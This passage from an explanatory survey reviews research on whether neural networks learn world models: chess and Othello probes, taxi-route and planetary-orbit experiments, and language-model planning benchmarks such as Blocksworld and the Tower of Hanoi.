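All 24 models made illegal moves. Purely random moves made the first model fail in two thirds of its games, so causing failures does not require an artificial opponent that can read the model's probabilities. If 99.9% of moves were legal regardless of position, a model making 70 moves per game would play an illegal one in only about 7% of games, so the failures must cluster in positions that are rare in ordinary test games. The model trained on human games appeared much less prone to illegal moves until random openings took it away from positions people usually reach.

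Many models, especially those trained to predict all legal moves, also broke down once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum in their training data. Some of the failures were therefore due more to game length than to not having learned the rules of chess.

Balogh and Jelasity also argue that in most of their models the board read by a probe plays no causal role in choosing moves. Training a model to report the board hardly reduced its illegal moves, and an attack designed to make the probe misread the board was weak. When that attack did lead the model trained on human games to make an illegal move, the move was also illegal on the probe's board about 81% of the time, so in those cases the network's activity contained enough information to rule it out.

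This is good evidence that a network can play illegal moves even when probes can read the board from its activations, but the broader conclusion is doubtful. Their probes read the last layer, and in Othello-GPT edits to the last layers also fail, even though the network uses the board in its middle layers. Brodjian and colleagues cite an earlier chess experiment in which edits did produce moves that were legal on the edited board.

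### From one game to large language models

Othello-GPT learned one small world with exact rules from millions of examples. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven general language models on Othello, including versions of Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and concluded that all seven had learned the board layout. But these models were also trained on the game itself, so the result does not show what a model learns about a situation that appears only in scattered texts. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that a general-purpose system will have at best local world models, which work in some contexts and not in others.

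Probes of ordinary language models give mixed evidence. Garg re-examined a study that had read the coordinates of places around the world from Llama-2's activity. The spelling of the names alone explained 61% of the variation, and the probes recovered 63% to 77% of what remained. For places within New York City, the probes were not clearly better than spelling. Probes for a user's age, gender or education did no better than a simple classifier based on the words of the conversation.

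Behavioural tests show more directly how well large models track changes. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of update, using computer variables as examples: setting a value once (x = 4), overwriting it with a new value, changing it according to its old value (x = x + 5), and copying or swapping variables (x = y). Leading Gemini, Claude and GPT models handled the first two kinds well. They did worse on the other two as the sequences grew longer, and scored near zero on the hardest problems. An Othello flip resembles the harder kinds because it depends on what is already on the board.

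Part of the difficulty is that language models, like the eight-layer Othello-GPT, have a fixed number of layers. If a standard conjecture in complexity theory holds, such a transformer cannot track the hardest kind of update over sequences of every length in a single pass. Writing out intermediate steps gives a model more passes. *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar, 2025) found that GPT-4 and Llama 3 could track state, especially when they reasoned step by step, whereas older models often started correctly and failed after a number of steps. For Othello, running code is more reliable still, because a short program can compute the board exactly after any number of moves.

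## Taxi routes and planetary orbits: accurate prediction without a correct model

A network can predict well and still have the wrong model of what it predicts. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) showed this with transformers trained to give taxi directions in Manhattan. Nearly every turn was legal, and many routes were the shortest possible. But the street map implied by one network's directions contained streets that cannot exist. Occasional forced detours also made two of the three networks fail on many routes. A 2025 follow-up found a similar gap between prediction and model in a network that predicted planetary orbits. Researchers still disagree about whether the fault lay in the network, its input or the test.

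### Directions without a street map

Each training example listed a starting point, a destination and a series of compass directions, such as "north, east, east". The training data did not include the map, which had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One network was trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that would be shortest under varying traffic, and a third on 91 million random drives.

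The networks produced valid routes for 96% to 99% of trips that were not in their training data, and the network trained on shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of these trips. A probe could identify the current intersection from each network's activity at least 91% of the time.

Legal turns are weak evidence of a correct map, because many different states allow the same next move. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs high, until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, without tracking the board, makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions, since columns rarely fill up before the end.

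Their own tests therefore look several moves ahead. They are based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about systems with a finite number of states. Two sequences that lead to the same state allow exactly the same continuations, while two that lead to different states differ in at least one continuation.

The compression test checks whether the network allows the same continuations after two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. For example, a driver can reach the same corner by going clockwise or anticlockwise round a block, and a network with a correct map would give the same options either way. The distinction test checks whether, after routes that lead to different states, the network identifies continuations that are legal in only one of them.

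To test the practical effect, the researchers also replaced some of the network's choices with random legal turns. Each choice had a fixed probability of being replaced, and the replacement always left a way to reach the destination.

| | Shortest routes | Routes with traffic | Random drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compression score (1 is perfect) | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction score (recall) | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
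| Valid routes, no detours | 99% | 96% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 1% detours | 69% | 52% | 99% |
| Valid routes, 10% detours | 8% | 3% | 100% |
| Valid routes, 50% detours | 0% | 0% | 97% |
| Valid routes, 75% detours | 0% | 0% | 74% |

The 1% row is the most informative. Training routes had fewer than 100 turns, and at that detour rate even a 99-turn route has only a 63% chance of including a detour. The network trained on shortest routes still lost 30 percentage points, so detours probably ruined about half or more of the routes that included them.

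The compression scores make the networks look worse than they are. For each pair of routes, the researchers sampled 30 continuations that the network rated as plausible after one route. The pair failed if any of them included a turn that the network gave a probability below 1% after the other route. When the test covered only the next turn, the network trained on random drives scored 100%.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each network's directions implied. They collected directions for 6,400 random trips and added a street to the real map only when a route would be invalid without it. The map from the network trained on random drives had streets labelled "northwest" that ran east, and others that would need flyovers. About a fifth of this network's routes on these trips were invalid. When the researchers put random errors into the same share of correct routes, the resulting map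 was much closer to the real one, so random errors do not explain the network's map.

However, this same network performed almost perfectly with detours on half its turns. An incoherent map does not by itself make a network fragile, and varied training seems to matter more. The amount of data cannot be the whole explanation, since the network trained on routes with traffic had over ten times as much training text as the one trained on shortest routes but did slightly worse with detours.

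Results in Othello followed the same pattern. The original Othello-GPT trained on random games had a compression score of 0.98 and finished 97% of games legally when software replaced 10% of its moves. The version trained on championship games had a compression score of 0.00 and finished only 5% legally under the same conditions. As in the later chess experiments, a network trained only on sensible play did badly once it left familiar positions.

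The study also tested language models from that time on puzzles about seating three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had enough clues to determine the seating. But when two sets of clues allowed the same arrangements, it treated the tested continuations the same way for both sets in only 21% of cases.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) give a plausible cause in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*. Next-word training does not force a transformer to compress the past into a state, because the transformer can look back at every earlier word in its context window. They add a second training task, in which a small network predicts the transformer's next internal activity from only its present activity and the next word. They prove that if both tasks succeed perfectly, the present activity contains everything from the past that helps predict the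 future. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that, on the taxi data, training a network to predict several turns at once improved its compression score, and a further training objective made its routes more robust to detours.

### Judging a network by what it learns next

Kepler could predict where the planets would be, but Newton's law also worked for cannonballs and tides. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) turns this contrast into a test. If a network has learned the right world model, it should rely on that model when learning a new task from a few examples. The paper calls the test an inductive-bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is what it tends to infer when the examples allow several answers. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, this one involves retraining the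 whole network and examining only its answers.

The experimenter first chooses a world model to test, written as a function φ that gives the state φ(X) for any input X. The next step is to invent a small dataset D by giving each state a random label, 0 or 1, and to retrain a copy of the network on some labelled inputs. The retrained copy, m̂_D, then labels other inputs. After many such datasets, two averages summarise the results:

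R-IB = E[ 1{m̂_D(X) = m̂_D(X′)} | φ(X) = φ(X′) ]

D-IB = 1 − E[ 1{m̂_D(X) = m̂_D(X′)} | φ(X) ≠ φ(X′) ]

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. So R-IB measures how often the network gives the same answer for inputs in the same state ("respecting state"), and D-IB measures how often it gives different answers for inputs in different states ("distinguishing state").

Take a counter that starts on the first square of a line and moves left (L) or right (R). The lists "R" and "RRL" both leave it on square 2, while "RR" leaves it on square 3. Suppose four retrained copies give these labels:

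| Dataset | R (square 2) | RRL (square 2) | RR (square 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two lists for square 2 get the same label in three of the four datasets, so R-IB is 0.75. Five of the eight comparisons between these lists and "RR" match, so D-IB is 1 − 5/8, or 0.375. Both scores are necessary because a network that always answered 1 would have a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of zero. With random labels, even a perfect learner would give different squares the same label half the time, so its D-IB here would average 0.5. The paper rescales its scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

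Vafa and colleagues ran this test on a five-square line and on Othello. They compared networks that had first learned to predict moves with networks that started from random weights:

| | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, random start | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained on moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM, trained on moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

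All the trained networks chose legal moves 99% to 100% of the time. On the line, scores were high with two or three squares and fell as the line grew longer. The LSTM, an older kind of network that updates a running summary after each move, did much better there than the transformer, as one would expect from Teoh and colleagues' explanation. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not raise the transformer's R-IB and lowered its D-IB.

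Part of the reason is that different Othello boards can have the same legal moves. The trained transformer's D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs, so it tended to treat boards as the same when it didn't need to distinguish them to predict the next move. When the researchers retrained another network to output the whole board, the incorrect boards it produced often still had exactly the right legal moves.

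The transformer trained on moves had evidently learned something useful about the board, even though it did not rely on the board alone when it had only 100 randomly labelled examples. In another experiment in the same paper, where the networks learned to report which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% from a random start.

### Orbits without gravity

The orbit experiment used 10 million simulated sequences, each describing a star with one to ten planets. The software divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate word. A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the planets' next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in new orbits, and its squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousand times smaller than the error from assuming that the planet didn't move.

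In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Because these are continuous, Vafa and colleagues used a version of the probe that measures how similar answers are instead of counting exact matches. After retraining on 100 small datasets, the network often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

The researchers then retrained the network to predict gravitational force, using orbits in our solar system with the correct force given at 1% of the points. Newton's law makes this force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The network predicted the force vectors at the other points poorly. A simple reference method did well when it was given the true state and copied the forces from the two most similar labelled points.

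In a larger test, the network learned the strength of the force from about 9,000 simulated systems. The researchers used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find a law that matched its answers. They repeated the search on five samples, which they called galaxies, and got five different formulas. One was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not depend on distance at all. The reference method's answers gave Newton's law all five times. A rerun with pairs of bodies of similar mass produced F ∝ m₁/exp(r), which is also wrong.

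The formulas are weaker evidence than they seem for the paper's conclusion that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. Each "galaxy" was a random draw of 1,000 points from the same test set, and symbolic regression returns a formula even when no law fits the answers well. Five odd formulas from similar samples suggest that the answers followed no simple law, but they don't show that the network contained five laws.

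The paper also includes a small test of three general language models, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five planetary systems, the models received the planets' coordinates at 450 points and the strength of the force at ten of them. They had to fill in the rest, and most of the results were poor. The masses are constant within a system, so a model that recognised the inverse-square law could have calculated every missing value from a single known one. But the models were not told that the numbers were forces, and newer models have since replaced all three. These models surely knew the law, so the result shows a failure to apply it spontaneously.

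In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* (2025), Vafa asks whether AI systems have yet moved from predictions to world models, and leaves open whether they can. The most important reply addressed that second question.

### Kepler or Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure first to the 7,000 bins. A network starts with an unrelated list of numbers for each bin, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501, along with the rest of the geometry of space. In the network that Vafa and colleagues had released, the best linear probe for a coordinate explained only 86% of the variation across bins, and a circular orbit appeared as a blurred cloud. Without accurate positions, a network cannot compute accurate distances or forces.

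A simpler experiment with sine waves showed how the problem depends on the number of bins V and the number of training points D:

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

Here R² is the share of the variation that the probe explains. Doubling the number of bins therefore requires about 2.2 times as much data to produce an equally good map of space. With 7,000 bins, improvement slowed once the amount of data was large, so more training alone might not have been enough.

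One remedy is to give the network the coordinates as continuous numbers, but Vafa and colleagues found that this worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that grow over a rollout and can send a planet into the Sun or off to infinity. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with slightly wrong inputs. With the best amount of noise, the network predicted better from continuous coordinates than from bins at every dataset size they tried.

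With a context of 100 past positions, the network's activity still matched Kepler's approach, which is to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, better than Newton's law. Linear probes recovered the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). With a context of only two positions, the probes instead recovered the force better, with an R² of 0.999 compared with about 0.9 for the ellipse.

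Two positions are enough because Newton's law needs only the present position and velocity, and the difference between two positions gives the velocity. If r₀ is the previous position, r₁ the present one and Δt the time between them, the next position is approximately

r₂ ≈ 2r₁ − r₀ + aΔt²

where a is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit of radius 1 has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). Without gravity it would continue to (1.020, 0.199). In the units of the experiment, with Δt = 0.2, gravity pulls it back by 0.040, to (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

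This calculation shows why the short context worked so well. After extending the straight line, the network has almost nothing left to compute except the acceleration, so to predict accurately it has to represent something close to the force. The experiment was easier than the original in one respect, because gravity was equally strong in every simulated system, whereas the star's mass in the original data varied from 0.5 to 5 times the Sun's. A planet's velocity can be calculated from two positions but its star's mass cannot, so the network would need more than two positions there.

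Liu and colleagues refute the pessimistic reading of the orbit experiment, that next-step prediction cannot lead an ordinary transformer to represent a physical law. But their results support the experiment's more modest conclusion. The network with the longer context predicted orbits better but represented force worse, so a developer who chose between the two networks by accuracy would pick the one that fits ellipses. That would be sensible for undisturbed orbits, but an ellipse fitted to a planet's past motion becomes wrong if a rocket engine or a passing star changes its course. Liu and colleagues speculate that the force-based network would generalise better to unfamiliar situations, but they did not test this.

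### Whether retraining erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test instead. They repeated the orbit experiment and found that retraining on forces damaged what the network had already learned. Before retraining, a linear probe's force estimates had an average correlation of 0.91 with the true values across 50 test sets outside the training range. The same kind of probe reached only 0.45 on the raw coordinates. After the whole network was retrained, the correlation fell to 0.05.

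The retraining data was narrow because every star in it had the mass of the Sun. Internò and colleagues found that the retrained network kept its information about mass but lost some about speed and distance. On their account, the original network contained roughly the right physics, and the inductive-bias probe overwrote it.

This is a fair warning against treating the probe as a measure of stored knowledge, but it answers only part of the 2025 paper. The narrow data came from the test on our solar system, but the test that produced the five odd formulas used thousands of systems with stars of different masses. The original network's physics was also approximate, since the probe's estimates were off by 24.5% on average. Vafa and colleagues set out to test how useful a network is when retrained for a new physical task, and one that loses its physics during ordinary retraining is of little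 help.

Both replies also depend on linear probes, and neither tests whether changing the force encoded in the network changes the predicted orbit. Li and colleagues ran a similar test with Othello boards. *Correcting a learned physical invariant improves world-model rollouts* (2026) gives a reason for caution, since four of six networks with random weights passed the threshold that its authors had previously used as evidence that a network had learned a physical quantity.

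In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) tested whether better physics brings better predictions. They trained orbit transformers with 7,000 bins per coordinate, like the original. Training a model to also report each planet's angular momentum, which is constant along an undisturbed orbit, cut its average squared position error over 128 steps from 1.08 to 0.14 AU². The size of the gain is uncertain because the runs without the extra task varied widely.

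Accuracy and physical consistency did not always improve together. Adding a component that computes the relative positions and motions of the bodies cut another network's error from 0.20 to 0.06 AU², but the drift in its planets' angular momentum rose from 0.45 to 0.61 on the paper's scale. Predicting force also remained hard, although the correct direction is always straight towards the star. After retraining with 25 known forces per orbit, the best of nine versions produced force directions with an average cosine of 0.54, compared with 0.34 for the basic transformer, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no agreement.

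### When no amount of data is enough

In some cases even a perfect learner could not recover the law. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares gravity, which weakens with the square of the distance, with a spring-like force that grows in proportion to distance. If both have strength 1 at radius 1, an object that starts there with a sideways speed of 1 follows the same circle at the same speed under either law. A network could predict this orbit indefinitely without any evidence about which force produces it.

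A different experiment can distinguish the two laws. An object released from rest at radius 2 accelerates inwards at 1/4 under gravity and at 2 under the spring law. The paper's example measures the distance once after a short fall. The predicted distances differ by about 0.138 and the typical measurement error is 0.1, so one release would identify the correct law about 75% of the time, and the average of ten releases about 98.5%. Yuan and Liu prove that, for a broad class of systems, a learner can recover the law to any desired accuracy exactly when some available experiment separates every pair of candidate laws.

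This does not explain the network's failure in the orbit experiment, because its training data included elongated orbits, which the two forces would shape differently. But it matters for agents, because an agent can set up a situation in which its candidate models make different predictions, while a system that only watches recordings is limited to the situations they contain.

Newer benchmarks give language models this kind of task. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) lets them explore simulated rooms with movable balls, where most scenes change one law of ordinary physics. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) requires them to submit an executable world model of moving particles and measures its error on test particles. One such program describes a central particle whose pull weakens with distance and a push that grows with distance.

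## Planning puzzles: Blocksworld and the Tower of Hanoi

In a planning puzzle, the solver knows the rules from the start and has to find a sequence of actions that reaches a goal. In games with hidden rules, such as those in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, the solver must also learn the rules. Language models did badly at planning puzzles until late 2024. By 2026, the best models solved slightly more problems in a demanding new set than leading planning programs did. Unlike those programs, however, the models can still return a wrong plan without warning.

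### Six actions with three blocks

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which are facts that must be true before it can be taken, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. Taking the same action in the same state always leads to the same next state. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold when it is taken and the goal holds at the end. A valid plan is optimal if no other valid plan is shorter.

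In Blocksworld, the most common test problem, a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table using four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Effects |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is on the table; the hand is empty |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y with nothing on it; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y has nothing on it |
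| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; nothing is on Y | X is on Y; the hand is empty |

Suppose block C is on block A, while A and B are on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The shortest plan has six actions:

1. Unstack C from A, which leaves nothing on A.
2. Put down C, so that all three blocks are on the table.
3. Pick up B.
4. Stack B on C, which achieves half of the goal.
5. Pick up A.
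6. Stack A on B, which completes the tower.

A plan that begins with "pick up A" is invalid because C is still on top of A. Tackling the two halves of the goal in the wrong order is a subtler mistake. If the hand puts A on B right after the second action, B cannot move onto C until A comes off again, and the whole plan takes ten actions. To avoid this, the solver has to predict what an action will prevent later.

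### PlanBench and its renamed puzzles

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) turned problems of this kind into a test for language models. Its software generates a problem, describes it in English, converts the model's answer back into formal actions and checks them against the rules. In one example, GPT-4 had to put an orange block on a red one. It first moved the red block unnecessarily and used six actions instead of four, but the plan was valid and counted as a success.

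Blocksworld has appeared in AI textbooks for decades, so a model might succeed by imitating solutions from its training data. PlanBench therefore includes "mystery" versions, which rename the actions and facts but keep the logic intact. "Pick up" becomes "attack", and "put down" becomes "succumb". Other versions use random strings as names. Renaming doesn't affect a conventional planning program, which treats all names as arbitrary labels.

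Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared two years of models on 600 problems with three to five blocks. None of the models in this table saw a worked example first:

| Solver | Ordinary names | Mystery names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 35% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 63% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 98% | 53% |
| Fast Downward (planning program) | 100% | 100% |

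The earlier models evidently depended on the familiar words. Even with a translation from the mystery names to the ordinary ones, GPT-4 solved only 10% of the problems.

OpenAI's o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, did far better but was still unreliable. It solved 37% of problems that used random strings for names. It solved 24% of larger problems with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. The researchers also made 100 of the small problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and wrote a complete plan for 54. Running o1-preview cost about $42 per 100 problems, while Fast Downward took a quarter of a second per problem on a personal computer.

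### Language models against planning programs

The most thorough recent comparison of language models with planning programs is *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), since updated with models from 2026. It used 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld, the box-pushing game Sokoban and several kinds of delivery. The largest Blocksworld problem had 477 blocks. The language models had no tools, and each planning program had 30 minutes and 8 GB of memory per problem.

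| Solver | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (standard planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

These results refute the claim that language models cannot plan. Renaming also hurts performance less than it did. It reduced the number of problems solved by 41% for DeepSeek-R1 but only 6% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

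Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning showed that it often recognised renamed domains from their structure, in four domains but never in the other four, so it might have been recalling strategies from training. But after renaming, the number of problems it solved fell from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it did not. If its scores depended on recognition, the fall should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognise.

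Gemini 3.1 Pro and Scorpion Maidu had similar totals but did well on different kinds of problems. Gemini solved 44 of 45 problems about making sandwiches for children, against 23 for Scorpion Maidu, but only 16 of 45 about planetary rovers, against 31. In Blocksworld, Gemini solved 34 and Scorpion Maidu 29. Gemini often moved every block to the table and then built the goal from scratch, a strategy that works on any Blocksworld problem and that a short program could carry out. A general planning program isn't given this strategy, so it has to search for a solution. Gemini still failed on 11 Blocksworld problems, and some of its errors probably came from carrying out the strategy. It also needed vastly more computing power than the planning programs, which run on a single processor core.

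Finding the shortest plan is usually harder than finding any valid one. Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, a Google DeepMind study, tested Gemini 3 Pro on Blocksworld problems where they could calculate the optimum directly. The model had to pull certain target blocks out of different towers and stack them. Each block in the way costs two actions, and so does each target block after the first, which stays on the table:

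shortest plan = 2 × (total blocks on top of the targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Four targets with 3, 0, 5 and 2 blocks on top therefore need 2 × 10 + 2 × 3 = 26 actions. Gemini 3 Pro found shortest plans for some problems with more than 100 targets, whereas LAMA had difficulty at about 25. Gemini also solved a version that disguised the towers as an abstract graph, though it began to fail on smaller problems.

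The comparison somewhat overstates the model's ability, because the formula works only when no search is needed. In the standard problems, the targets are in separate towers, so the solver can clear them one after another. When each tower held two targets, the model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved optimally fell from 21% to 10%. These figures also fit poorly with the paper's description of the model's plans as almost perfectly optimal. If the model solved 58% of the standard problems but found the shortest solution to only 21%, many of its plans were longer than necessary.

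### The same problem in different notation

Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, measured the effect of names more directly by replacing the names in 40 Blocksworld problems in stages. An older model, Qwen 2.5-72B, solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. The problems were otherwise identical, so the difference must come from the wording, although 40 problems are too few to measure its size precisely. The model attempted every problem, but it wrote more illegal and malformed actions when the names were unfamiliar.

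The layout of a problem can matter even more than its names. *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, a study from the 2026 ICLR machine-learning conference, gave models the same kind of maze either as a list of which cells connect or as a visual grid. On mazes from 5×5 to 7×7 cells, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% from the lists but only 16% to 34% from the grids. The study also tested GPT-5-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-Chat. When asked several questions about distances in the same maze, the models seemed to work out each answer without building on earlier ones.

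The study concludes that language models do not form robust spatial world models. The format effect alone is weaker evidence for this, because a list of connections states the maze's transition rule, while a model given a grid has to infer it. A model could be good at planning routes but bad at reading walls from a grid. Three of the four models are also smaller, cheaper versions of their developers' systems, so the gap may differ in size for the strongest models. But the result shows that a high score in one format does not guarantee success in another, which matters for an agent that has to read its surroundings from a screen.

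### Proposing plans and checking them

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, a co-author of PlanBench, has long argued that language models produce plans by approximate retrieval. On this view, they assemble something that resembles plans in their training data without verifying that each action is legal. They can propose plans but are poorly suited to checking them, so something else has to do it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) cites earlier experiments in which models' criticism of their own plans made the plans worse, while a sound external checker improved them.

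Kambhampati's remedy, LLM-Modulo, puts the model in a loop with such a checker. The model proposes a plan, and the checker tests it against the formal rules. If an action's preconditions do not hold, the checker reports the problem and the model tries again. In the three-block example, it would reject "pick up A" because C is on A. The system returns only plans that pass, so every plan it returns is correct as long as the rules are. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, by 2024 this method had solved 82% of a set of Blocksworld problems and 70% of a set from a delivery domain, with models that did much worse alone.

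Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on renamed problems are hard to reconcile with the view that models plan only by retrieval. There is still a strong case for checking plans externally. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 problems that Corrêa and colleagues gave it, and they needed a checking program to identify the failures. A language model may return an invalid plan that looks fine, whereas a conventional planning program that runs out of time returns nothing. Checking also takes little computation, since the program only has to step through the plan once.

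The drawback of a checker is that somebody has to supply correct rules. The checker is a world model, and nobody has written one for most websites and offices. Language models can help with this problem. *EvoPlan* (2026), a robot-planning system, uses a language model to propose plans and a validator to return errors for repair. One of its Blocksworld tests renames the actions but states the goal in ordinary words. Fast Downward solves every problem in the other versions and none in this one, because the formal rules don't connect the two vocabularies.

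Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested how models act without a checker's help. They gave four models tasks in plain English and compared every action with a hidden set of formal rules. The best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote the whole plan in advance. When agents acted step by step through tools, and an illegal action ended the attempt, none solved more than 40%.

Acting step by step should have been no harder than planning alone, because an agent can request the task description, write a complete plan and then carry it out. The agents changed the state far more often than they looked at it, and most failures came from attempting an action whose preconditions did not hold. They also recognised fewer than 10% of the impossible tasks. At least one of the models, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, was small and old by 2026, so these scores are weak evidence of how the best current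 agents perform.

### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple drew wide attention by arguing in *The Illusion of Thinking* that reasoning models fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They used four puzzles whose size they could vary, including Blocksworld and a game of jumping checkers.

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To move n disks, the player first moves the upper n − 1 to the spare peg, then the largest disk to the target peg, and then the n − 1 on top of it. The shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

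The fourth puzzle is a river crossing. Several actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini solved the small puzzles, but beyond a certain size their accuracy fell to almost zero. The drop began at seven or eight disks in the Tower of Hanoi. Near that point the models also wrote less reasoning, although they had plenty of room for more. They did no better when the prompt spelled out the solution method. The length of the solution did not predict difficulty across puzzles. With ten disks, Claude made about 100 correct moves before its first mistake, but in a river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves, it made only about four.

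*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written largely by the AI model Claude Opus, blamed the design of the experiments and made three main objections.

The objection about the river crossing is correct. With three seats in the boat, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, but the models still scored zero for failing to solve it. Apple's researchers dropped these cases from a revised version of their paper and pointed out that most of the failures began at three pairs, where a solution exists. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal et al., 2025) then tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on solvable versions only. The model reliably solved the puzzle with 100 pairs in a four-seat boat and with three pairs in a two-seat boat, but often failed with four or five pairs in a three-seat boat, where the solutions are short but leave very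 little choice of moves.

Output limits explain the models' failures only on Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 13 or more disks. The models could write at most 64,000 tokens, or pieces of words, and each move takes about ten. A full list of moves takes about 2,550 tokens for eight disks and 41,000 for 12, but exceeds the limit for 13. Lawsen suggests that models sometimes cut their lists short before reaching the limit, and some did write that they were stopping to save space. But stopping early cannot explain why the first illegal move in eight-disk puzzles typically came at around move 40. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, and it still began to fail at around eight disks.

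The remaining objection is that the models knew the solution. When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, but the result is unsurprising, since the algorithm is in many textbooks. Shojaee and colleagues replied that they had deliberately excluded tools to test whether a model can carry out the steps itself. Both points are fair. For the many agents that can run code, being able to write the program matters more than being able to carry out the steps, though it helps less when no known algorithm fits the problem.

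### Small errors and sudden collapses

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro, on nine puzzles and found that accuracy still often fell by more than half once a puzzle passed a certain size. They expected genuine reasoning to get worse gradually, so they took the sudden drops as a sign that the models were relying on brittle rules of thumb.

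For the Tower of Hanoi, the paper's own formula undermines this inference. A puzzle with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so small risks of error compound. If each move independently has a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of a perfect solution is 77% for eight disks, 36% for ten and 1.7% for twelve. A solver that understood the puzzle perfectly but made errors at this rate would also appear to collapse.

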